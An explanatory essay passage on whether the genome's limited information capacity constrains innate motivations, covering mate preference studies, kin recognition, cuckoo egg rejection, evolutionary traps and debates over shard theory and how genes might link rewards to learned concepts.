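People may not know what they seek in a partner. In 2008, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked students about their ideal partners before a speed-dating event. Men rated looks as more important than women did, and women rated earning prospects as more important than men did. But when the students chose among people they had met, neither quality affected one sex's choices more than the other's.

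Speed dating with students is an unusual situation, so Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*. They asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they valued each of 35 qualities in a partner. Participants then rated a partner, or someone they were interested in, on the same qualities and reported how they felt about that person. If people with more attractive partners are happier with them, attractiveness matters in practice, regardless of how much people say they value it.

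People preferred partners who matched their ideals, but the effect was modest. How well a partner matched someone's overall pattern of ideals predicted that person's feelings about the partner with a standardised coefficient of 0.19, which fell to 0.11 after the researchers allowed for qualities that nearly everybody likes. For single qualities, the average was 0.04. Both sexes underestimated how much attractiveness mattered to them, women more so than men. Women overestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, and men underestimated it.

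Age shows a similar gap. Another 2025 study led by Eastwick, *No Gender Differences in Attraction to Young Partners*, examined about 4,500 blind dates arranged by a matchmaking company. Men and women were both slightly more attracted to younger partners, although women usually say they want older ones.

These results don't show that stated preferences are irrelevant, because people use them to decide whom to meet, and a matchmaker who follows a client's wishes has already removed most of the unsuitable candidates. Husbands are also older than their wives on average in most countries, though this could reflect who is available and what families expect as well as attraction.

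The results make surveys a poor guide to the preferences that selection produced. When a woman says she wants a man with good prospects, she may partly be repeating what she has learned about what makes a good husband. Her attraction to a man she meets may depend on his face and voice, which the brain's reward system could assess with much simpler detectors than it would need to judge his prospects. A survey may therefore show how precise people's ideas about partners are without measuring how precise their innate motivations are. The claim that a narrow genome gave men and women exact and different tastes in partners has less support than the surveys suggest.

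### Recognising relatives

Two relatives who have children together risk passing on two copies of the same harmful gene. Helping relatives, on the other hand, can spread one's own genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 that helping increases inclusive fitness when

$$r b > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the relative, and $r$ is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. An animal that could sense $r$ directly could follow this rule exactly. But nobody can see another person's genes, so selection had to use proxies.

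In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as small children do not find each other sexually attractive as adults. This *Westermarck effect* would normally prevent sexual attraction between siblings. Researchers can't test it in ordinary families, because siblings who grow up together also know that they are related, and nearly every society forbids them to marry.

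In Israel's kibbutzim (collective farms), unrelated children of about the same age ate, slept and bathed together in a children's house, and no rule stopped them from marrying later. In 1971, the sociologist Joseph Shepher reported on nearly 3,000 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together.

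The expected number is unclear, however, because a peer group contained only a few children of the opposite sex, all about the same age, and young adults met many other people during military service. In 2009, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published interviews with 60 people who had grown up this way. Few recalled an aversion to their peers, and many recalled being attracted to one. Shor and Simchai thought the closeness of the group discouraged romances that might have disrupted it.

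Taiwan provides a stronger test because the marriages took place there. Some families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf used household records for thousands of women to compare these *minor marriages* with marriages between people who met as adults. Minor marriages produced fewer children and were about three times as likely to end in divorce.

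Poverty or low status might explain this, since minor marriages were cheaper and less respected. But Wolf also found that, within minor marriages, couples had the most trouble when the girl had arrived before she was about three, and less when she had arrived later. Low status doesn't easily explain this effect of age, since all these marriages were of the same kind. Mistreatment of adopted girls might still explain part of it, if those who arrived youngest were treated worst.

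In both places, people knew that they were not related to their childhood companions. If the Westermarck effect is real, it is triggered by living together in childhood, regardless of what a person knows about kinship.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection*, looked for the cues people use to recognise their actual siblings as kin. They asked several hundred people how long they had lived with each sibling, how often they did favours for them, whether they would donate a kidney to them, and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with them. Two cues predicted the answers about helping and disgust: having seen one's mother care for the sibling as a newborn, and the number of years the two had lived together as children.

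An older child can see its mother nursing a younger sibling, but the younger child can't have seen her nursing the older one as a baby. In the study, among people who had seen their mother care for their baby sibling, the number of years the two had lived together had no additional effect. Among people who had not, more years together went with more willingness to help the sibling and more disgust at the idea of sex with them. If siblings simply grew closer over time, the number of years should have affected both groups.

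These results rely on self-reports, and nobody assigned siblings to live together or apart, so families that separate their children may differ in other ways. But it is hard to think of a general theory of family closeness that would predict that kindness and sexual disgust both switch between cues in the same way.

A simple calculation shows how a cue can stand in for relatedness. Suppose that in ancestral groups, 90% of children who grew up in the same household were full siblings and the rest were unrelated. These are invented numbers. The average relatedness of two such children was then

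$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.45.$$

A mechanism that treated every childhood housemate as having a relatedness of 0.45 would have worked well. It would have used the same value in a kibbutz children's house, where the true value was close to 0. This error could occur even with ample genetic information. Without a sense that detects genes, a mechanism specified with more bits could refine its estimate only by using more cues, such as physical resemblance.

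As with the voles' mates and the chicks' mothers, the inherited part is a rule for choosing individuals whom the animal learns to recognise. The rule could be short, given face recognition and memory. It has to connect a measure of time spent together in early life to at least two existing motivations, increasing helping and reducing sexual attraction.

### Baby faces

In 1943, Konrad Lorenz suggested that a large head, high forehead, big eyes, round cheeks and small nose make adults want to care for the young. He called this combination the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 by altering photographs of 17 babies to exaggerate or reduce these features. They asked 122 students how cute each baby was and how much they wanted to look after it. The exaggerated versions scored higher on both.

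Because the experiment altered the same baby's face, differences in temperament, expression or photograph quality can't explain the result. It shows that the proportions matter to adults. But the students had seen babies all their lives, so it doesn't show that people who had never met a baby would respond the same way. What the students said about caring for a baby in a photograph also may not predict how they would treat a crying one.

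The response extends to animals and toys. Marta Borgi and colleagues reported in 2014 that children aged three to six found dogs and cats cuter when the researchers exaggerated the same proportions in the animals' faces. Robert Hinde and Les Barden measured a museum's collection of teddy bears in 1985 and found that the bears' foreheads had grown larger and their snouts shorter over the decades. Manufacturers took advantage of the response by making more of the bears that people liked and bought.

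These errors don't show that the genome lacked bits, because we would expect humans to respond to puppies with either a narrow channel or a wide one. A detector for large eyes and a high forehead is simpler than one that also checks for fur, so a shortage of bits might explain why the check is missing. But finding a puppy appealing did humans little harm, so selection for the check would have been weak anyway. Dogs may have had the most to gain from the response, since their ancestors did better if people fed them.

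The preference doesn't fit human babies perfectly either. Prarthana Franklin and colleagues found in 2018 that adults rated babies' faces as less appealing shortly after birth than at six months, although newborns need at least as much care. Besides responding to the template, parents learn to recognise their own child and become attached to it, and the hormones of pregnancy and birth may contribute to this. As in chicks, the template may mostly help start the attachment.

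### What twin studies can show

Twin studies seem to offer a more direct way of measuring how much genes contribute to human values. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait is more alike in identical twins, genes probably contribute to it. In the simplest model, the *heritability* of a trait, meaning the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences, is

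$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}),$$

where $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins and $r_{DZ}$ is the correlation between fraternal twins. If the correlations are 0.5 and 0.25, the heritability is 0.5. The model assumes that families treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones, at least in ways that affect the trait.

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used such studies to criticise *shard theory*, which the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had recently proposed. Pope and Turner argued that human values are mostly learned, and that the genome supplies only crude reward circuitry to start the learning. Miller called this a relatively "Blank Slate" view.

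Miller pointed out that twin studies have found moderate heritability for political, religious and moral values, and for personality traits that affect what people find rewarding. A 2015 review of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49, and for most traits it found little sign that growing up in the same home made twins more alike. He argued that if people learn their values from those around them, the shared home should matter more and genes less.

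He also argued that learned values should become less heritable with age, as experience accumulates. The best-known evidence suggests the opposite, though it concerns intelligence, which is not a value. Estimates of the heritability of intelligence rise from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Helpful behaviour also becomes more heritable between the ages of two and seven.

Pope replied that he had never expected heritability to be low. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory is about how genes have this effect, and Pope thought it ruled out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner gave mathematical ability as an example. It is heritable, but our ancestors did no algebra, so selection can't have written algebra into the genome. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain parts of the brain learn, or how their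 neurons are first connected.

Byrnes explained the effect of age in a similar way. Suppose that Alice's innate reward function would make her find authoritarian ideas appealing, but she grows up without hearing any. She has no such views as a child, but as an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, and the ideas appeal to her when she comes across them. Her identical twin, raised elsewhere, would probably end up with similar views for the same reason. On this account, heritability rises with age because people have more chances to find what suits them. Byrnes said he did not know what sort of reward function could have this effect.

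These replies are convincing about what heritability can prove. Miller's evidence refutes the view that upbringing determines values, but it can't distinguish a genome that specifies a political opinion from one that adjusts a person's sensitivity to threats. Miller also argued, without relying on twins, that because animals reliably respond to predators, mates and offspring, development must have some way of producing the right motivations, even if nobody understands how. Turner largely agreed, but doubted that genes could specify a circuit that is active only when a person thinks about an abstract idea such as death.

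Heritability is even less useful for judging bandwidth, because it measures only differences between people. Nearly everybody has two eyes, and most people who don't have lost one through accident or illness, so the heritability of having two eyes is low, but genes are essential for growing them. Similarly, if every baby rejected bitterness equally strongly, a twin study would find no heritable variation, even though the response is probably the most clearly innate part of disgust.

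High heritability doesn't show that selection has added information, either. Mutation alone can produce genetic differences, and by Worden's measure selection adds information when it makes a trait less variable. So if a value differs widely between people for genetic reasons, selection has not yet made it uniform, perhaps because the value had little effect on fitness or because different values worked best in different circumstances.

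## Where innate motivations miss their targets

If low bandwidth limits how precise motivations can be, animals' mistakes should show it. But a motivation can miss its target for at least four reasons, and only one of them is a shortage of genetic information:

- Selection may have supplied too few bits for a finer template. Animals should then keep making a costly mistake even after selection has acted against it for a very long time, and even though their senses can register the difference.
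- The situation may be new, so that selection has never acted on the mistake. Populations that have lived with the situation for longer should then do better.
- The senses may provide no reliable cue. Animals should then be unable to learn the difference either, and they should lean towards whichever mistake costs them less.
- Another species may have evolved to imitate or exaggerate the cue. We would then expect the deception and the defences against it to improve together.

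### Red spots and giant eggs

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on their parent's yellow bill. When Tinbergen showed chicks various models and counted their pecks, a thin red rod with white bands attracted more than an accurate model of a gull's head. Ethologists call this a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that provokes a stronger response than the real thing. Adult birds make similar mistakes. According to *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, they preferred to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped "egg" of the wrong colour.

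Tinbergen's results were less tidy than his later accounts of them. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated his test of which colours chicks prefer. According to a news report reproduced in *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, his original design again made black look more attractive than red. When the researchers showed each colour equally often, which Tinbergen had not done, the chicks tended to peck more at red. The spot also affects adult gulls. *Families on the spot* (2009) reports that when researchers enlarged the spot on one parent in pairs of yellow-legged gulls, the other parent doubled its feeding effort.

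A rule such as "the redder, the better" takes fewer bits than a description of a real bill, so these mistakes are consistent with a narrow channel. But adding an upper limit to the rule would take little information. Choosing one of 32 levels takes 5 bits, which selection could supply in 500 generations even at 0.01 bits per generation. Wild gulls never encountered Tinbergen's red rods, so a chick that inherited the limit would have had no advantage.

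Learning can also produce exaggerated preferences, through an effect that *Endless forms of sexual selection* describes as *peak shift*. An animal that learns that a grey disc brings food and a darker one doesn't may then respond most strongly to a disc lighter than the grey one. Experience supplied the details of this preference, so an exaggerated response alone doesn't show that the genome lacked bits.

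### Beetles on bottles and mayflies on roads

In 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male Australian jewel beetles were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with rows of small glass bumps, so they resembled the wing cases of a very large female. Ecologists call this an *evolutionary trap*, which occurs when people change an animal's surroundings so that a cue that once led it to something useful now leads it to something useless or harmful.

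Mayflies find water by looking for horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Smooth water reflects this kind of light. In 1998, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that mayflies also lay their eggs on dry asphalt roads, which reflect light in the same way. Before there were roads, a mayfly that relied on polarised light would rarely have laid its eggs in the wrong place.

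Chen and Macosko describe a timing trap. Caribou use day length to decide when to migrate, but the plants they eat respond to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, so migration no longer matches the food supply. Measuring day length more exactly would not help the caribou. They would need a different cue, but they probably can't sense the temperature at a distant feeding ground.

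Even a general tendency can harm an animal when its surroundings change. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* points out that an animal that avoids unfamiliar food may then be as badly off as one whose mouth can't handle the food. Avoiding anything unfamiliar takes very little information to specify and usually protects an animal where most of its food stays the same.

In all these cases, the mistake involves something that was rare or absent while the motivation evolved. A species with much greater genomic bandwidth would probably make the same mistakes, at least at first, because selection can't correct an error that no animal has yet made.

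### Mistakes that a perfect template would still make

Some old, common errors would remain however detailed the template was. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* models prey that must decide whether to flee. The animal senses a cue, such as a rustle, whose strength averages 0 without a predator and $y$ with one. The cue varies by chance, so its strengths in the two situations overlap. The animal flees when the cue exceeds a threshold $t$. In the model, $y/2$ is the unbiased threshold, and prey with a lower one are "gullible" because they flee from many harmless things.

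Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions based on noisy cues, gives the best threshold. If the cue varies along a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a predator is present with probability $p$, a missed predator costs $m$ and a false alarm costs $f$, then the best threshold is

$$t^* = \frac{y}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{y}\ln\frac{(1-p)f}{pm}.$$

Suppose that $y = 2$, $\sigma = 1$, one rustle in ten comes from a predator, and missing a predator does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The best threshold is then about $-0.2$. An animal using it flees from 58% of harmless rustles and fails to flee from only 1.4% of predators. Any other threshold would do the animal more harm on average, even though this one looks very imprecise.

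A few bits are enough to specify this threshold, and more bits would hardly improve it. Sharper senses would help much more. If $y$ were 4, the best threshold would produce false alarms for only 8% of harmless rustles. The mouse that runs from a harmless bird and the motmot that avoids a harmless snake are probably making this kind of mistake. But sharper senses also take genetic information to build, so a missing cue may sometimes reflect a shortage of bits elsewhere in the genome. In other cases, no sense could supply the cue, as when people judge how closely they are related to someone.

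### Cuckoos and their hosts

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds. After hatching, the young cuckoo pushes out the host's eggs or chicks, and the foster parents raise it as the only chick in the nest. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* notes that a week-old cuckoo can beg as loudly as a whole brood of the host's own chicks. The cuckoo exploits the parents' response to loud begging, which normally leads them to feed hungry young.

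The exaggerated call doesn't work on every bird. Researchers played recordings of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that male swallows then fed their chicks less often, and that females did so when the recorded cuckoo had been raised by a more usual host. This would make sense if cuckoos' calls have evolved to suit their usual hosts.

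Brood parasites, the birds that rely on others to raise their young, help separate the possible causes of a mistake. A host that accepts a foreign egg can lose its whole brood, and some species have faced this danger for much longer than others. If low bandwidth fixed how finely birds could distinguish eggs, a host species should not get much better at it, however long it had been exposed.

Hosts of brood parasites seem to get better at recognising foreign eggs. According to *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*, hosts generally recognise them better where parasitism has been heavier or has lasted longer, and populations with no history of parasitism have little or no such ability. *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* adds that some hosts have acquired the ability rapidly under heavy parasitism. However,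 a rapid change could partly reflect learning rather than genetic change.

Hosts respond less consistently when cuckoos disappear. Some lose the ability to recognize foreign eggs, but others keep it. In *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, red-billed leiothrix, a songbird people had introduced to a place without cuckoos, still rejected almost all foreign eggs on the first day. Some apparent losses may be measurement errors, because *Model eggs fail to detect egg recognition in host populations* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that artificial eggs can fail to reveal an ability that a population still has.

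Cuckoos may also not be the only cause of egg rejection. Some birds lay eggs in the nests of their own species, and *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* (Samas, Hauber and colleagues, 2014) used experiments at 1,057 thrush nests to test whether rejecting other species' eggs is a by-product of defences against this. If so, selection still improved egg recognition in response to a real harm, but a population's history with cuckoos would be a poor measure of how strong that selection was.

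Comparing hosts in the same place helps show what determines precision. The cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays its eggs in the nests of small warblers. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011, *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*) swapped eggs between nests of the same warbler species in Zambia and recorded which eggs the birds threw out. They also measured how much two eggs differed in colour, brightness and pattern, as a bird would see them.

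Eggs from different tawny-flanked prinia females differed in appearance by an average of 0.65 on this scale, compared with only 0.38 for red-faced cisticolas. Prinias rejected foreign eggs only when the eggs looked very different from their own, whereas red-faced cisticolas noticed much smaller differences. A third species, the rattling cisticola, was intermediate in both respects. Spottiswoode and Stevens then simulated a cuckoo finch laying at random and found that varied eggs and fine discrimination protected hosts about equally well.

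Precision therefore seems to have evolved furthest in the species that most needed it. A crude test is enough for a prinia because a parasite's egg rarely resembles its own. But three species would fall into this order by chance one time in six, so the comparison needs repeating with more hosts.

Fork-tailed drongos, another African bird, show how fine the discrimination can become. African cuckoo eggs match theirs almost perfectly on average. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo, choosing a similar-looking one where possible. The drongos accepted only about a third of these eggs. From these results, Lund and colleagues calculated that drongos would reject 93.7% of real cuckoo eggs. Each female drongo lays one type of egg throughout her life, and the type varies between females, so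 no cuckoo egg can match them all. In six of the nests, the drongos mistakenly threw out one of their own eggs.

Accepting only 6.3% of cuckoo eggs corresponds to about $\log_2(1/0.063) \approx 4$ bits of information about what a particular female drongo's eggs look like. Because eggs differ between females, a template shared by all drongos could not supply those bits, which probably come from learning. In *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014) found that first-time breeders among great reed warblers accepted foreign eggs, while older females fine-tuned their discrimination as they laid. In a model in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, hosts evolved stricter tests and parasites evolved better imitations when learning played a larger role.

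Learning can't explain all egg rejection, because *Ejecting chick cheats* reports that first-year birds of many host species already reject foreign eggs. But a host with a narrow genome can recognise its eggs precisely if it inherits a rule for learning what they look like, much as chicks learn to recognise their mother.

It is harder to explain why birds that can spot a slightly wrong egg will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size. Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognize chicks would be dangerous. A host can learn what its own eggs look like fairly safely, because most of them are still in the nest beside the cuckoo's. But if a cuckoo had taken over the host's first nest, the host would see only the cuckoo chick and learn to recognize that as its own. It might then accept cuckoos for the rest of its life and reject its own young.

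*Ejecting chick cheats* points out that this argument applies only to learned recognition. An innate template for the host's own chicks would avoid the problem, and some hosts do reject cuckoo chicks. Biologists long assumed that almost none did, but few had tested this thoroughly. Where hosts accept the chicks, the genome's low bandwidth could be the reason, if the template requires many mutations that help only in combination. Or hosts that already reject most cuckoo eggs may gain little from recognising the chicks too. The common cuckoo's specialised races are also fairly young, so their hosts may have had little time to evolve a defence.

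### Sweeteners, rich food and contraception

For human ancestors, sweetness usually indicated sugar. Artificial sweeteners trigger the same taste receptor but provide little or no energy. Chemists discovered saccharin in 1879, about seven generations ago, so selection has had almost no time to act. Selection pressure is also weak, because eating sweeteners rarely prevents people from having children.

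Mammals have a second way to detect sugar. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues offered mice sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Mice that could not taste sweetness also learned to prefer the sugar, because sensors in the gut signal to the brain when sugar arrives. These sensors make the motivation more precise in mice than taste alone would allow, since they can distinguish sugar from an artificial sweetener.

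Rich food involves both a new environment and something like an evolving opponent. Chen and Macosko list calorie-dense food among the things people have an innate drive to seek, and suggest that modern products exploit such drives. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives the example of chocolate, whose makers have adjusted their recipes for the greatest effect. A company that keeps its best-selling recipes can change its products far faster than natural selection can change its customers' appetites. More genomic bandwidth would narrow this gap but very probably not close it.

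Contraception is the clearest case of a human motivation no longer leading to reproduction. For most of human history, people who wanted sex usually had children whether or not they planned to, and parents' attachment helped keep those children alive. A separate desire to reproduce may therefore have made little difference. The contraceptive pill has been available since 1960, about three generations. At Worden's limit, selection could have added about three bits of information to the whole species in that time.

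### Why people don't aim at inclusive fitness

The largest apparent miss is that people don't try to maximise their reproductive success, even though evolution selected for it. Very few people with money and good health have as many children as they could, or pay strangers to raise them.

A forum post about training AI, *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used to*, argues that humans did not evolve to want inclusive fitness because our ancestors had no concept of it. No one wanted it even slightly, so selection had no such desire to strengthen. In the post's terms, the genome had no "knob" for this desire that a mutation could turn up. This resembles Yudkowsky's point about rotten food, that an animal could not act on a desire for fitness without also knowing what leads to it.

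A commenter replies that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. The number of grandchildren is a very good proxy for inclusive fitness, and counting them requires no knowledge of genes. The commenter thinks a person whose only goal was to have many grandchildren would have more descendants today, and probably would have had more in ancestral conditions too. Yet the commenter likes the idea of a couple of grandchildren, dislikes the idea of 100, and says that comfort, curiosity and status usually matter more.

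This is one modern person's introspection, but few people do organise their lives around the number of their grandchildren, so the missing concept can't be the whole explanation. In reply, the post's author agrees that having a concept is not enough. People would also have had to use it in their plans, carry out those plans, and do better as a result than people who followed their ordinary desires. Genes would also have had to affect how strongly they did this.

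The commenter suggests several reasons why these conditions might have failed. Working out how a friendship today affects how many grandchildren someone will have takes time and effort, and our ancestors may have been poor at such long-term planning. Evolution also works by modifying what already exists, and genes affect goals so indirectly that perhaps no small mutation could have made this goal dominant.

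Planning for grandchildren may also have been less of an advantage than the commenter supposes. A person would usually be old before finding out whether a plan had worked. Hunger, fear, lust and affection give quicker guidance, and in ancestral conditions they led to roughly the same result. If planning had no advantage, selection would not have favoured it, however many bits selection could add to the genome per generation. Nobody has measured how well people who planned for grandchildren would have done, so whether planning had an advantage remains the main point of disagreement.

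Bandwidth could matter here if a suitable mutation was possible but very rare, or if the goal required many mutations at once. A larger population produces more mutations in each generation, so the right mutation or combination might have appeared. This explanation fits the fact that people don't pursue fitness directly, but the others fit it equally well.

### Which misses point to low bandwidth

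The table lists the most likely main cause in each case, though several causes may contribute.

| Miss | Most likely cause | Evidence that bandwidth limits precision? |
|---|---|---|
| Gull chicks peck at red rods | No past selection for an upper limit | Weak, since a limit would take few bits |
| Beetles court bottles, mayflies lay eggs on roads | New situation | No, except that low bandwidth slows the correction |
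| Prey flee from harmless things | Unreliable cue | No |
| Hosts accept cuckoo eggs | Evolving opponent | No, since hosts improve when selection is strong |
| Hosts feed cuckoo chicks | Evolving opponent, and learning is risky | Possibly |
| People use sweeteners and contraception | New situation | No, except that low bandwidth slows the correction |
| People don't aim at inclusive fitness | Disputed | Unclear |

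A simple model shows why low bandwidth can slow a correction without limiting how precise a motivation eventually becomes. Let $g$ be the gap between what a motivation responds to and what it would be best to respond to. In each generation, selection closes a fraction $s$ of the gap, and changes in the environment widen it by $v$:

$$g_{\text{next}} = (1-s)g + v.$$

The gap settles at $v/s$. If the environment stays the same, $v$ is zero and the gap disappears whether $s$ is large or small. If the environment keeps changing, a species with half the $s$ ends up with twice the gap.

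After a sudden change, the gap shrinks by a factor of $1-s$ per generation. After three generations, 97% of it remains if $s$ is 0.01, and 73% if $s$ is 0.1. The real values are unknown, but contraception is so recent that even much faster selection would probably have left most of the gap in place.

The model assumes that selection can always narrow the gap, which requires a usable cue and helpful mutations. A miss would be strong evidence that bandwidth is the limit if those conditions held, the danger was old and costly, and the animals still did not improve. Hosts that feed cuckoo chicks come closest, since the chicks look so unlike their own. To make that case convincing, biologists would have to find hosts that have faced cuckoos for a very long time, lose many broods to them, and can learn in an experiment to tell cuckoo chicks from their own, but still raise them in the wild.

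## How a fixed reward signal can attach to a concept learned later

A bird that has learned to tell a cuckoo chick from its own will prefer to feed its own only if that learned distinction connects to an inherited motivation. But the bird's DNA was fixed before it learned anything. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that, for most of the things people care about, genes can't directly connect learned concepts to motivations.

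### Turner's argument

Genes can easily wire up a detector for something the senses pick up. The cells that carry signals out of the eye grow in much the same place in everyone, so a developing brain can attach a circuit to them before the animal has seen anything. Turner's example is a circuit that detects cute faces from retinal input and triggers a reward.

Fear of death is different because children have to learn the concept of death. The neurons that come to represent it are probably in the cortex, which Turner thinks starts out with largely random connections. Experience and chance determine which neurons those are, so genes can't specify in advance a circuit that is active only when a person thinks about death. The same goes for thoughts about cheating on a partner, falling for a scam, or meeting someone of higher status. Turner accepts that genes influence how people feel about all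 of these, but he denies that they do it by building a detector for each concept.

He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the network has no concept of a tree. After training, the concept is somewhere in its parameters, but they are unlabelled, so the engineer can't write code beforehand that reads the network's estimate of how many trees there are.

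Turner says that at least one of three things must be true:

1. The problem is solvable, evolution solved it, and people could solve it for AI as well.
2. Evolution solved it in a way that people can't copy.
3. The genome can't refer directly to most of the concepts that matter in human thought.

Turner favours the last. One objection is that concepts may form in predictable places. The brain's first visual area learns to detect edges, later areas learn shapes, and the concept of a person might always form in the same position relative to these. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind divide up functions very differently, so their concept of a person is probably somewhere else. If people cared about others because of a circuit that checked the usual place, people born blind would not care about others, but they do.

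One commenter replied that a different layout doesn't show the concept has moved, because nobody knows how the brain's layout relates to the computations it performs. The objection is fair, but it only makes Turner's conclusion less certain. Turner acknowledges that checking a location is just one way to find a concept.

At first he thought there was less than a 4% chance that evolution had found some other way to detect when a person is thinking about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of the word "innate". In October 2024 he raised it to 30% after learning of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen examples to a chosen part of the network. If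 the brain did something similar, a concept might form in a roughly predictable place.

### Why more bits would not help

The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so specifying one takes $\log_2(1.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 34$ bits. If the same neuron represented death in everyone, the genome could specify it with only slightly more information than the 25 bits estimated for the motmot's fear of coral snakes. Even at a hundredth of a bit per generation, selection would accumulate those 34 bits in 3,400 generations. But if the neuron differs from person to person, the 34 bits will be wrong for nearly everyone, and a million more bits won't help. A real concept probably involves many neurons, which doesn't make it any easier to find.

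A commenter on Turner's essay suggested using mutual information to state the problem more exactly. The adult brain is $b = f(g, e)$, where $g$ is the genome and $e$ is the environment, and $h(b)$ is some feature of that brain. The mutual information between $g$ and $h(b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the genome reduces uncertainty about the feature. If $h$ is the location of a learned concept, Turner's argument implies that this number is close to zero. If $h$ is whether the animal fears snakes, the number could be much larger, at least across all possible genomes. The puzzle is how genes can influence what an animal fears without specifying where its concept of that thing will be.

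In most of the proposed answers, the genome supplies a rule for finding the learned concept, and experience determines where in the brain that concept is. Low bandwidth could still limit how good the rule is, since a long, subtle rule takes more bits than a short one.

### A crude detector that trains a better one

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell proposes a mechanism he calls *correlation-guided proxy matching*. In this proposal, an older part of the brain contains a simple innate detector, and a newer part learns a more precise category for much the same thing. Both respond to the same events, so they tend to be active at the same time, and the brain can use this correlation to connect the detector's motivation to the learned category. After that, further learning in the newer part also refines what triggers the motivation.

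A simple calculation shows why a crude detector can be enough. Suppose that a hen is present half the time and that a chick's detector is wrong at one moment in five. Picking out one neuron in a billion takes about 30 bits. Comparing the neuron with the detector at one moment supplies at most

$$1 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits},$$

so about 110 independent moments could identify the neuron that represents the hen. These numbers are invented, and they assume that all the other neurons fire at unrelated times. But they show that experience can supply the 30 bits quickly, so selection doesn't have to.

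Other learned categories that are active at nearly the same times cause more trouble. If a person raises a chick, the innate detector may match the chick's category for that person. Cannell expects errors like this when early life is unusual, because the link has to form during a limited period. He also suggests that people sometimes get angry at objects because the innate trigger for anger is crude. With jealousy, lust might first fix attention on one person, and cues such as that person's smiles and glances at someone else would then trigger the jealousy. These explanations are plausible, but Cannell fitted them to behaviour that was already well known.

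The best evidence for proxy matching comes from imprinting, where a coarse preference precedes recognition of an individual. Cannell also notes that the older brain regions have separate senses. Both observations fit his theory, but they don't show that correlated firing makes the connection.

A learner trained on labels from a crude detector might copy the detector's mistakes. In a discussion with Byrnes, Cannell gave the example of training a cat recogniser with labels from a poor cat detector. He thought the cortex could do better than its labels because it also learns what cats usually look like. A stuffed toy might fool the detector, but it would be unlike most of the cats the brain had seen.

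Byrnes thought the innate detector was probably in the superior colliculus and the learned link in the amygdala. He argued that all visual signals reaching the amygdala have passed through at least one stage of locally random wiring. A learning circuit can work out which of these inputs are useful, but a fixed detector needs inputs that carry the same information in every animal. Turner's problem therefore also arises between two parts of the same brain.

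Turner was not persuaded that proxy matching explains much beyond imprinting. He thought imprinting involved no concept inaccessible to the genome, because a chick can see its mother. He could not think of a proxy for "this person is cheating me" that seemed plausible. Cannell answered that his method is reliable only when early life is fairly normal.

Pope agrees that innate circuits can use the senses to influence what an animal learns, but he thinks most human values form through reward. If an innate detector triggers a reward, the animal will learn whatever categories help it get more of that reward, so no circuit has to search for a particular concept. Another commenter argued that both processes would help an animal and expected brains to use both.

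Children born blind still become attached to people, so the innate proxies for people cannot all be visual. Either a single detector also uses voice, touch or smell, or there are several detectors that use different senses.

### Stored examples and signals from the body

Proxy matching relies on the animal meeting the right thing early in life. Another commenter suggested that the genome might itself carry a few examples. In his deliberately silly version, it encodes ten pictures of trees, and the adult brain finds the neuron that responds most strongly to all ten. Ten black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 dots would take only 2,560 bits, or 320 bytes. Selection could supply that in 256,000 generations at a hundredth of a bit per generation.

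The commenter did not expect real genomes to store pictures. He argued that genes could identify a concept by the conditions it has to meet rather than by its location. The conditions for death, for example, could be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves the people who die unable to act. A concept that met most of these conditions would be close enough, even in a culture that believed in ghosts.

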